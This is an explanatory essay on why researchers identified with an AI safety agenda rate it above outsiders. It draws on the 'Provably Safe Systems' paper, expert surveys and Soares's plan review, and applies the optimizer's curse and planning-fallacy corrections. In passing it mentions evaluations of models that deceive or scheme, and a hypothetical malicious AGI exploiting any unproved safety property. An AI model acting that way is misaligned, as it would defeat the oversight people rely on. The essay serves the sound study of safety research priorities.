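# Why the owners of an AI safety approach rate it as more decisive than outsiders do

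## What it means to own an agenda and call it decisive

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including the loss of human control over systems more capable than their makers. People in the field pursue several approaches and disagree about which would reduce the danger most.

An *agenda* is a line of safety work with its own method and its own account of how it reduces risk. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read the computations inside a neural network, so that people can check what a model is doing without relying on its answers. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can, for example, help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, so that developers and governments know when to hold it back. Alignment training adjusts a model's behaviour toward what people want,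 often using human ratings of its outputs. Researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematically that software meets a written specification. Governance researchers work on the laws, standards and treaties under which companies build AI. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and they were most enthusiastic about interpretability, evaluations and governance research, with no single favourite.

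A *lever* is an agenda considered as a means of reducing AI risk. Interpretability, for example, is a body of work, and we treat it as a lever when we ask how much danger it would remove. People identified with a lever tend to rate it higher than well-informed people who aren't, and the difference between the two ratings is the *owner-outsider gap*.

### Owners and outsiders

An *owner* is a person, team or organization that originated an agenda or is publicly identified with it. Owners are usually easy to find. For example, the *Guaranteed-Safe AI* entry in Shallow Review's catalogue of safety agendas lists people under "Some names", and anyone listed there is an owner. Ownership comes in degrees, and a researcher who joined one of the agenda's teams last year is a borderline case.

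An *outsider* is anyone who judges an agenda without owning it. The most useful outsider is an informed neutral, who knows the technical work and has no agenda of their own at stake. Many outsiders are uninformed, and may give low ratings only because they haven't read the papers. Others own rival agendas. They often know the subject well, but they compete with the owner for the same grants, recruits and attention. An interpretability researcher who calls evaluations overrated may be underrating evaluations for much the same reasons that they overrate interpretability. Anyone who treats rivals as neutral judges will therefore tend to overstate how much owners overrate their own agendas.

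### The ladder of claims

Someone who speaks up for a lever can mean any of five things, here in rising order of ambition:

1. **Useful.** Work on the lever reduces risk by some amount.
2. **Best at the margin.** The next researcher or the next million pounds reduces risk more here than anywhere else.
3. **Necessary.** Advanced AI will not be safe enough without it.
4. **Sufficient.** The lever, if it succeeds, would by itself make advanced AI safe enough. This is the *sufficiency claim*.
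5. **The only path.** The lever would be enough, and nothing that leaves it out would be.

The claims don't all entail the ones below them. A necessary lever can be a poor choice for the next researcher if hundreds already work on it, and a sufficient lever need not be necessary, since another might also be sufficient. Each step up requires different evidence. A measured benefit shows that a lever is useful. Showing that it is best at the margin requires comparing it with other uses of the same money. Showing that it is necessary requires an argument that every alternative fails, and showing that it is sufficient requires an account of every route by which an AI system could do serious harm.

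Evidence that a method is useful, however much there is, doesn't show that the method is sufficient. Dickson gives an example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool usefully guaranteed that the onboard software would not fail through its own bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software. Taken at face value, those figures mean that perfect verification would lower the failure rate from roughly 50% to roughly 40%. A short circuit, for example, could still end the mission. Verifying a hundred more programs would give the engineers more evidence that verification removes bugs, but no new information about short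 circuits.

### "The only path to controllable AGI"

The clearest example of the strongest claim in AI safety is a paper that two physicists turned AI researchers published in September 2023, *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work.) Both men were clearly owners. The Decoder, a technology news site, described Max Tegmark as president of the Future of Life Institute, which had called that spring for a pause in AI development, and Steve Omohundro as founder and chief executive of the startup Beneficial AI Research.

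In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed letting neural networks discover knowledge and algorithms, then having AI rewrite what the networks had learned as conventional software that carries a proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would refuse to run anything without such a proof. A proof may be extremely hard to find, but a program of about 300 lines can check it, so people would have to trust only that small checker, not the AI that wrote the code.

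Tegmark and Omohundro argued that only proof of safety is enough. They started from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. From this, and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they reasoned that if a safety property of a system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. Evidence short of proof won't help, because an adversary can fake it.

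That argument supports a weaker claim than the title. At most it shows that, inside a formal model, somebody can break any property that hasn't been proved. It doesn't show that the property written down is the one people care about, or that the model matches the physical machine. The argument also depends heavily on the word "guarantee". Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which humanity has extremely high confidence of safety. If only the second counts as success, then proof is necessary more or less by definition. Someone who would settle for the first has no reason to accept that proof is "the only path".

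The claim also weakens within the paper. In the abstract, provable safety is the only path that "guarantees" safe, controlled AGI. By the eighth section it is "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk, and a few paragraphs later it "may be" the only guaranteed solution. In the list of research problems at the end, the two concede that no amount of technical safety work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its government, which means provable safety is not sufficient on its own. The paper rates rival agendas lower, calling alignment training valuable but inadequate and passing evaluations necessary but not sufficient.

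Readers who liked the method objected to the title. Bayesian Investor's review, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), concludes that the strategy is plausible. The copy on LessWrong says that the "only path" section "goes a bit too far", since a missing proof signals danger only if the properties demanded are exactly the ones needed and the search for proofs has unlimited computing power. If the world coordinated to require the strategy, the reviewer estimated, it would have about a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk.

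Commenters on the forum criticized the specification. One asked for a mathematical function that takes the pixels of an image and returns the probability that it shows a dog, which is much easier to specify than "don't help terrorists". The commenter said the best anyone can do is train a neural network on dog pictures and declare whatever it computes to be the specification, which means trusting the network after all. Omohundro replied that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that the first ones could be digital versions of existing rules for biohazard laboratories. He agreed that choosing the rules is "not at all trivial".

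Dickson criticized the other weak point, the match between model and world. He argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless to people would require simulating its effects on a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years, when the state of the art in 2022 was simulating one minimal cell for 20 minutes. A commenter objected, with some justification, that this was uharitable because the proposal included narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The narrower version does look more feasible, but it is also much further from "the only path", because the synthesizer could still make a pathogen missing from the list.

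A third critic shows how hard it is to find a neutral one. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* said they liked formal verification as part of a portfolio, but complained that many papers over-claim for it. The speaker also said they had spent a good part of their career on Hypothesis, a software-testing library that skips formal specifications and relies mainly on randomized search. That background makes the speaker unusually well informed, but also an owner of a neighbouring method.

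Since then the agenda has done well as engineering, and much of the talk around it has become more modest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 signatories included Tegmark and Omohundro, presented "a family of approaches" instead of a single path. In late 2025 the field's newsletter dropped "Guaranteed Safe AI" from its name and became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its author explained that the word "guarantee" doesn't bring to mind layers of imperfect defences, and that easier, less controversial work offered more to gain.

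The best measurements come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-authored. It gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code plus a proof that the code complies. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in the proof language Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 82% in Dafny, a language built for verification. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark reported these figures that November in a talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), and said that his group was verifying the code of the messaging app Signal. He still wanted people to deploy verified software extracted from the most powerful neural networks instead of the networks themselves, but he did not repeat the phrase "only path". He conjectured that smarter networks will be able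 to export a larger share of what they have learned.

The largest related effort with published plans is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's research agency ARIA. It is a separate project, though David Dalrymple, who led it for almost three years, appears in the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper and, according to his comment under *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, had compared notes with Tegmark beforehand. The hope in the programme's original thesis, from early 2024, was to build consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers". In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on such a scheme had become less likely. The programme, which runs to the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, which is a worthwhile aim but near the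 bottom of the ladder.

If verification is useful, it deserves grants, but if it is the only path, much stronger measures start to look reasonable. Tegmark proposed one such measure in an earlier talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, where he said that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

### Two parts of the gap

When an owner claims more than an informed outsider would, two different things may be going on. The owner may be saying more than they believe, or believing more than the outsider does. Write *P* for the owner's public claim, *B* for the owner's private belief and *O* for the informed outsider's belief. Then

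*P* − *O* = (*P* − *B*) + (*B* − *O*).

The first bracket is *presentation* and the second is *judgement*.

Suppose the owner of an interpretability agenda and an informed neutral observer both estimate how much the agenda's success would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. In this invented example, the owner says 60% in a funding appeal but 40% in private, with nothing at stake, and the observer says 25%. Of the 35-point gap between the funding appeal and the observer's estimate, 20 points come from presentation and 15 from judgement. An anonymous questionnaire might remove most of the 20 points but would not change the other 15. Branding and funding mainly affect what owners say, while selection into agendas, planning errors and personal attachment mainly affect what they believe.

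Presentation can also narrow the gap. A cautious owner who believes 40% but says 30% in public appears to be only 5 points above the neutral party's 25%, when they actually disagree by 15 points. Replacing the neutral party with a rival owner who says 10% widens the original gap from 35 points to 50, even though the original owner has changed nothing.

Owners and outsiders sometimes seem to disagree only because they are answering different questions. Suppose an owner thinks the agenda would reduce risk by 40% if it succeeds and by nothing if it fails, and gives it an even chance of succeeding. The owner's overall estimate is then a 20% reduction. An outsider who also estimates 20% overall agrees with the owner, but comparing that figure with the owner's 40% suggests a 20-point gap. Such mismatches occur in practice; McLean warned that the interviewees had often answered subtly different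 questions.

*B* is hard to determine for real owners because nobody can observe it directly. The 2023 paper's title says "the only path", but its text says "may be", which suggests that the title was partly presentation. This is only a hint, because the hedged sentences are public statements too, and both men may have believed the title as written.

Even a large judgement gap doesn't show who is wrong. Owners have usually spent years on the problem. They know about unpublished results and failed attempts, and they may see an answer to an objection before anyone has written it down. The 15-point gap in the example could exist because the owner's rating is too high, because the neutral hasn't caught up with the last year's work, or both.

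Formal verification offers an example of each kind of uncertainty. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon do much of the work of proving programs correct. Benchmark results two years later suggest that an outsider who rated the agenda lower because they doubted this forecast would have been wrong. Dalrymple, himself an owner, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. But these results don't test the owners' optimism about the specification problem. Bursuc and colleagues gave the models a finished formal specification for every task, so the models' success rates don't show whether anyone can write one for "harmful virus".

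## How far owners and outsiders differ in AI safety

Measuring the gap between owners and outsiders requires both groups to rate the same agendas on the same scale. Two surveys of AI safety researchers have come close to this. In one, almost all the ratings of a field came from its own specialists. In the other, researchers of all kinds rated all the main directions, but the published averages don't separate the people who work on a direction from those who don't.

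### Specialists rating their own fields

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues ranked technical research on AI reliability and security for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They divided the field into 105 sub-areas in 20 categories. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate these, and 53 did.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each sub-area on a scale from 1 to 5. The *importance* statement was that solving the sub-area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The *tractability* statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

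O'Brien and colleagues picked papers as examples of each sub-area and started their invitation list with those papers' first authors. Respondents then chose the categories that matched their expertise and could skip anything unfamiliar. So they mostly rated their own fields, such as evaluations or security. They wouldn't have owned every sub-area in the categories they chose, but few can have been neutral about the category as a whole.

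The 53 respondents supplied 546 ratings, or about five per sub-area. These were the top six:

| Rank | Sub-area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade people or recognize their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
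| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

First place depends on three people who all gave the sub-area the top score for importance. If one more person had rated its importance 3 ("neutral"), it would have dropped to joint fourth, and a 2 would have dropped it to joint eighth. Eight of the top fifteen sub-areas have only three or four ratings on each scale, and another 29 had too few to rank. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

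IAPS's *Expert Survey* also reports that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one sub-area 4 or more on both scales, which the institute's summary page presents as "broad optimism" about the field's opportunities. But this bar is low. The average respondent rated about ten sub-areas, mostly in their own field, and people who have spent years in a field are likely to find something in it worth funding. If someone rates ten sub-areas and has a 30% chance of scoring any given one that highly, the chance that they score at least one that highly is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Across 53 people, that comes to 51 or 52. A respondent could therefore be unimpressed by seven sub-areas in ten and still count as an optimist. This is a rough check, since real ratings aren't independent and some people rated far fewer than ten.

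O'Brien and colleagues write that they can't confirm whether respondents favoured their own areas, because they collected the responses anonymously. They had tried to limit the problem by asking everyone to stick to their own expertise, so that any favouritism would be more uniform across areas.

It is reasonable to use specialists' ratings of their own areas to rank those areas, provided favouritism is about equally strong in every field, which O'Brien and colleagues had no way to test. If every specialist adds half a point, the order barely changes. But the half point is still in the score, so the ratings don't help a funder who wants to know how promising the top area is.

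The specialists didn't rate everything highly, and work on the basic theory of machine learning came near the bottom. Nine people rated iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme in which a person and an AI assistant solve problems together and the next assistant learns from the result. They gave it 4.00 for importance but only 3.22 for tractability. These scores may be candid, but a specialist who wants a bigger budget would also say that an area is important and that $10 million won't be enough. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas may need longer and larger programmes.

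None of these scores can test a sufficiency claim, since the importance question asked only whether solving a sub-area would significantly reduce risk.

### Researchers rating the whole field

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran a survey in 2024 with roughly the opposite strengths. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, describes the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on the forum LessWrong. About 18% were leading an alignment organization or helping to lead one, so the sample included twenty or so people who were owners by almost any definition. Respondents rated how promising they found the research directions in Shallow Review's catalogue and predicted how the community as a whole would rate those directions.

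Evaluations and interpretability ranked highest. Methods for training and correcting current kinds of models came next, followed by plans to have AI do the alignment research. Theoretical approaches, including provably safe architectures, ranked last.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called provable safety the only path. A year later, Berg and colleagues surveyed a broad sample of researchers, who put it in their least favourite group of approaches. This is about the closest either survey comes to showing a gap between owners and outsiders on a particular approach, but it's hard to interpret because the survey asked which directions were promising, whereas the 2023 paper was about what could *guarantee* safety. Someone could believe that only a proof would guarantee safety and also that nobody will find one in time.

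The respondents predicted the community's priorities much better than its other views. For example, they thought their colleagues expected AGI within five years, which most did not, and they overestimated how much the community values high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. Since they predicted priorities well, an owner of an unpopular agenda probably knows that it's unpopular and rates it highly anyway, so telling owners what everyone else thinks may not shrink the gap much. This inference is weak, though, because the accuracy is for the whole group. A hundred people can predict the ranking of agendas correctly on average even if the few owners of each agenda overestimate its popularity.

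Respondents generally doubted both that alignment research was on track to solve alignment and that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. These answers make it unlikely that most people in the field believed their own agenda was both sufficient and likely to succeed. But someone who is pessimistic about the field may still believe that their own underfunded agenda is what it lacks.

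AE Studio is also an owner, because it pursues what it calls neglected approaches. Berg and colleagues took the respondents' pessimism as support for pursuing more of them. They disclosed their interest, noting that their own work would probably fall in the unpopular theory category. The doubts about coverage support their reading much more than the doubts about being on track do, because someone who thinks the field is behind might want ten times as many interpretability researchers, or want companies to build AI more slowly. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents seemed to support slowing or pausing AI development.

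Berg and colleagues also suspected that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because those fields offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. That may be true, but they didn't test it. An owner of evaluations could make the equally untested claim that theorists prefer problems no experiment can settle.

AE Studio released the anonymized responses, and some respondents had said where they worked. If the released data still link employers to ratings, someone could compare the ratings evaluations got from staff at METR, which specializes in evaluations, with the ratings they got from everyone else. The comparison would be crude, because the respondents who named an employer came from about two dozen organizations, so most organizations can have had only a handful of respondents. And an employee of Anthropic or OpenAI might work on any of several agendas.

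### What the owners said they had claimed

Some of the gap may not exist, because outsiders can be wrong about what owners believe. A public argument from 2022 shows how this happens. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares (2022) reviewed about fifteen plans for making advanced AI safe. Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment. He judged each plan by whether it dealt with what he called the *sharp left turn*, a point at which an AI system's abilities start to generalize far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not.

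Most of the plans failed. He counted nine or more that either assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. Two might improve safety slightly if other work solved the core problem. One more, natural abstractions (the idea that very different minds will form many of the same concepts), could help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations, and he was willing to add a sufficiently ambitious version of interpretability. About three tried to solve part of the problem itself, and MIRI supported all three.

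Soares himself noted that MIRI funds, or offers to fund, almost everyone whose original work he sees as helping with this problem, so it was "no coincidence" that he felt more positive about them. An ownership effect would produce this pattern, but so would honest grantmaking, since a funder who chooses the work he rates highest will rate his grantees' work highly.

He wasn't promoting MIRI's research in any ordinary sense, either. He expected such work to take a century at the last decade's rate of progress. So he gave all the work low ratings, though MIRI-supported work got somewhat higher ones. A more optimistic outsider might rate that work as highly as he did, or even higher.

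Soares wrote most of the review as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he didn't show most of the real researchers his drafts. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways. The researchers replied in two quite different ways.

Some owners said they had never claimed to solve the problem. Soares had criticized Truthful AI, a proposal to build and regulate AI systems so that they don't state falsehoods. A co-author replied that it "was not trying to solve the hard bit of alignment". The co-author hoped that institutions for truthful AI would leave society better placed to tackle alignment, and that the work would attract talented people who might learn something useful for alignment.

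The person who mainly wrote the proposal's appendix on alignment said much the same, but quoted a slightly less modest passage from it. According to the appendix, truthfulness that scaled to very capable systems "might provide a solution outright", though it would run into many of the difficulties alignment researchers already knew about. A researcher working on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to get an AI system to report what it knows, also replied that the method was meant as one ingredient, not as a way to handle the sharp left turn.

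If the owner never claimed the approach would be sufficient, the owner and the outsider don't differ on that point. Soares and the co-author agree that truthfulness wouldn't be enough. They may still disagree about how useful it would be, but that's a smaller disagreement, and an outsider who faults the owner for overclaiming is mistaken.

One owner was less restrained. This commenter had designed an agent that they said provably won't try to kill everyone if its designers set one parameter high enough, and they were baffled that almost nobody talked about it. The design was intractable in its current form and might need an enormously long training period, but the commenter considered these "computer science problems, not philosophy problems". The owner and outsiders could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much work is left.

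Replies of the second kind conceded that the plans wouldn't survive a sharp left turn, but considered one unlikely. Soares had combined the views of two researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, into those of a single imaginary opponent. One of them replied that he thought the scenario unlikely and was trying to solve the problem in the scenarios he did expect. The other gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%.

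This disagreement is real, but it's about the future of AI and not about any particular agenda. It can produce a large gap between people who agree completely about what a plan would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two researchers both think a plan would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5% if there's a sharp left turn and by 40% if there isn't. The first puts the chance of a left turn at 90%, and so expects a reduction of

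0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

The second puts it at 20% and expects

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%.

All 24.5 points of the gap come from the forecast, so an outsider would be wrong to attribute it to pride of authorship, even if the second researcher owns the plan. But ownership may also bias the forecast. Researchers have a reason to hope there won't be a left turn if their method fails after one, and a reason to keep expecting one if they are known for warning about it.

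### A measurement that would work

Soares is a harsh rater, and other people are generous ones. Agendas also differ in how good they are. Comparing raw scores mixes both of these differences up with the effect of ownership. The simplest model that keeps them apart is

rating = rater leniency + agenda quality + ownership effect,

where the last term applies only when people rate their own agenda. To estimate it, you need both groups of owners to rate both agendas. Here is an illustration with invented ratings on a five-point scale:

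| | Rating of interpretability | Rating of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Evaluations researchers | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Interpretability researchers rate their own agenda 1.0 higher than they rate evaluations, and evaluations researchers rate theirs 0.8 higher than they rate interpretability. A group's general leniency in rating doesn't affect either figure, because each one compares two ratings by the same group.

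Quality is still in there. Call the true advantage of interpretability over evaluations *d*, which may be negative. The first figure is then the ownership effect plus *d*, and the second is the ownership effect minus *d*. Adding them removes *d*:

ownership effect = (1.0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9.

Subtracting them instead gives *d* = (1.0 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.1, so interpretability scores very slightly better. Applying the same steps to the columns shows that interpretability researchers are 0.1 more lenient. Nearly all of each group's preference for its own agenda is therefore an ownership effect.

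The four ratings are just enough to calculate these quantities, so they can't also test the model. The ratings would be the same if the agendas were equally good and the groups equally lenient, but ownership added 1.0 to interpretability researchers' ratings of their own agenda and 0.8 to evaluations researchers' ratings of theirs. The average effect of ownership would still be 0.9.

Part of the gap can also come from rivalry. If both groups add 0.5 to their own agenda and take 0.4 off their competitor's, the calculation again gives 0.9, although only 0.5 of that is owners overrating themselves. To separate overrating from rivalry, you'd need neutral raters, and also an agenda in which neither group has a stake, to show how lenient each group is when it has nothing to gain. Even if owners did overrate their own agenda, that wouldn't show that owning it changed their judgement, because people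 who already think highly of an agenda are more likely to join it.

Respondents to the IAPS survey mostly supplied the ratings behind the 4.5 and the 4.3, and gave few ratings for the other two cells. Nobody can tell from those two numbers alone whether an agenda deserves 4.5, or deserves 3.6 and gets another 0.9 from its owners.

The ranking is also unreliable if ownership effects differ between sub-areas. Suppose two sub-areas each score 4.25 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, which multiply to a promise score of about 18.1. Suppose also that ownership adds 0.4 more to both scores in one sub-area than in the other. Without that excess, the favoured sub-area would score 3.85 × 3.85, or about 14.8. It would lose more than 3 points, and only 4.25 points separate first place from fifteenth in the survey.

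AE Studio's respondents rated directions well outside their own work, so they came much closer to rating every direction. But an average across all respondents still favours agendas that have many owners in the sample. If a third of the respondents worked on interpretability and the ownership effect was 0.9, it would raise interpretability's average by 0.3. A theoretical agenda with three practitioners among 125 respondents would gain about 0.02. Some of the enthusiasm for evaluations and interpretability could therefore come from the number of respondents who already work on them.

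A proper measurement wouldn't need many people. Suppose the difference between a person's ratings of the two agendas has a standard deviation of 1.2 points within each group, which is a guess. With 25 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the ownership effect would be about 0.33, so an effect of 0.9 would be easy to detect. The total of 50 people is slightly fewer than O'Brien and colleagues had for 105 sub-areas.

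## Selection and planning errors among sincere researchers

Researchers tend to join the agendas they already rate highly. This *selection effect* can create a wide gap between owners' and outsiders' ratings even when everyone is honest and nobody's judgement is biased. Honest researchers can also make planning errors, because people who forecast from the details of their own plan tend to expect too much of it.

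### The highest of five estimates

Suppose a field has five agendas, each worth exactly 4 on a ten-point scale, though nobody knows this. Each researcher estimates the worth of all five and joins the one they rate highest. The estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, but noisy. Their errors have a standard deviation of 2, so roughly one estimate in three is off by more than 2 points.

The average estimate of any given agenda is 4. The average estimate of the agenda a researcher *joins* is much higher, because the highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

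4 + 1.16 × 2 ≈ 6.3.

A researcher's five estimates add up to 20 on average. That leaves 13.7 for the four agendas they turned down, or about 3.4 each.

If interpretability and evaluations are two of the five, interpretability researchers will on average rate interpretability 6.3 and evaluations 3.4, and evaluations researchers will give roughly the reverse ratings. Comparing the two groups would show an apparent ownership effect of 2.9 points, even though owning an agenda changed no one's ratings.

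Owners overrate their agenda by 2.3 points, while everyone else underrates it by 0.6, since a person with a higher estimate would probably have joined. To get an accurate rating, you would have to ask people who studied all five agendas and never meant to join any of them.

The gap between owners' and outsiders' ratings doesn't measure errors that both groups share. If all the researchers have read the same paper exaggerating an agenda's promise, outsiders overrate the agenda as much as its owners do. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a rating is right.

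Decision analysts call the general result the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. It grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations for 30, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If 30 agendas are each worth 4 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, a researcher choosing among them would, on average, rate the winner about 8.

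Real agendas presumably aren't all equally good, and true differences weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler simulated this for three options with evenly spaced true values, but their original figures were too low. After a reader pointed out an error in the simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, more than doubled the expected disappointment for a spacing of one standard deviation, from 0.22 to 0.54. The last column here converts their corrected figures to the ten-point scale, with noise of 2 points:

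| Spacing between options (standard deviations of noise) | Chance of picking the best | Expected disappointment (standard deviations) | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.1 |

AI safety probably belongs nearer the top of this table than the bottom. Jan Leike, then a leading alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the alignment problem was "still so vague and confusing" and that experts disagreed a lot about the most promising directions. If noise were small compared with the true differences, nearly everyone would pick the same agenda. (Some of the disagreement may come from different forecasts about AI, as with the sharp left turn, and not from noise.)

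### Shrinking an estimate toward the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as partly noise and move it toward what you'd have expected before looking at the details. Call the expected worth of a typical agenda *m*, the prior mean, and the researcher's estimate *x*. The corrected estimate is

*m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

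The true variance measures how much agendas actually differ in worth, and the noise variance measures how inaccurate estimates of a single agenda's worth are. If agendas hardly differ but estimates are very inaccurate, *w* is close to 0 and a high rating is very weak evidence that an agenda is better than average.

Now let the five agendas differ, with an average worth of 4 and a true standard deviation of 1. The noise is still 2, so *w* = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Estimates now vary for two reasons, and their combined standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The top one averages 4 + 1.16 × 2.24 = 6.6. Shrinking it gives

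4 + 0.2 × (6.6 − 4) ≈ 4.5.

That is the chosen agendas' true average value. Researchers therefore gain about half a point by choosing carefully instead of picking at random, but a researcher who takes the raw estimate at face value thinks the gain is 2.6 points. Shrinking the estimates also reduces the gap between the agenda a researcher joined and the average of the other four, from 3.25 points to 0.65.

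Shrinking the estimates can reverse their order only if some are noisier than others. Suppose a researcher rates a new agenda 7 and an established one 6, with noise of 3 points for the new agenda and 1 for the established one. The weights are 0.1 and 0.5, so the corrected ratings are 4.3 and 5.0, and the established agenda ranks higher. If nobody corrects for noise, agendas without results yet will tend to rank higher too often.

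For the same reason, the top of the IAPS ranking is somewhat doubtful. Averages of only three or four ratings are noisier, so they are more likely to be very high or very low.

The formula's prior is hard to set because nobody has measured how much agendas differ in true worth. If the standard deviation of true worth were 2 instead of 1, *w* would be 0.5, the top rating would average 7.3, and the formula would shrink it only to 5.6. An owner can also say that their agenda belongs to a better class, with a higher mean.

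One way to limit this argument is to estimate the prior from the ratings themselves. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, both Smith and Winkler's paper and an overlapping one that the blogger published a year later use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which does roughly this. Disagreement between people rating the same agenda gives an estimate of the noise, and any further spread between agendas' average ratings suggests true differences. But an error that all the raters share, such as one they picked up from the overexcited paper, would still look like a true difference.

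### Doubters leave

Selection continues after people join. Suppose 100 researchers work on an agenda and all rate it 5.5. Two years later, half of them have had encouraging results and rate it 7, while the other half rate it 4. The average is still 5.5. Then 40 of the doubters leave for other work. The remaining 60 now give an average rating of

(50 × 7 + 10 × 4) / 60 = 6.5.

The owners' average rating has gone up by a point because 40 doubters left, not because anyone who stayed became more confident. A survey of the people still working on the agenda would miss those 40, who are now some of its best-informed outsiders. They rate the agenda 4, so their departure also widens the gap by lowering the average rating among outsiders who know it well.

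Each of these researchers has drawn a reasonable conclusion from their own results. None of them needed motivated reasoning, where people argue toward a conclusion they want. But the 50 enthusiasts may have been lucky, and they could learn a lot from the 40.

The strength of this selection effect in AI safety depends on why people leave. Researchers also leave for money, for family or because they've fallen out with an employer, and those departures are weak evidence about the agenda.

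### The plan seen from inside

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described how people can know that similar projects ran late and still expect their own to finish on time. They called this the *planning fallacy*. It comes from what they termed an internal approach to prediction, now usually known as the inside view.

A planner starts by breaking the job into parts and working out how to do each one. Nothing in this process prompts the planner to look at how earlier projects went. The planner then considers what might go wrong. On a building site, materials might arrive late, workers might strike or the weather might turn bad. The planner sets each of these aside because it is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen may be quite high. With ten independent mishaps at 5% each, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

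Careful planners add some slack, but usually too little, because they start from their original estimate and don't adjust it enough. Detailed knowledge and intense involvement worsen the error by making the project look unique, so that the record of other projects seems irrelevant. Few people know an agenda in more detail than its owners, or are more involved in it.

In the external approach, or outside view, the planner asks how long similar projects usually take. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes causes the planning fallacy, but noted that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it.

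Kahneman and Tversky's remedy also moves an estimate toward an average. In their example, a publishing expert thinks a book will sell 12,000 copies, when similar books average 4,000. About 80% of the time, the expert can tell which of two manuscripts will sell more, which Kahneman and Tversky convert into a rough correlation of 0.6 between predictions and outcomes. The corrected forecast is the average plus 0.6 of the 8,000-copy difference, or 8,800 copies.

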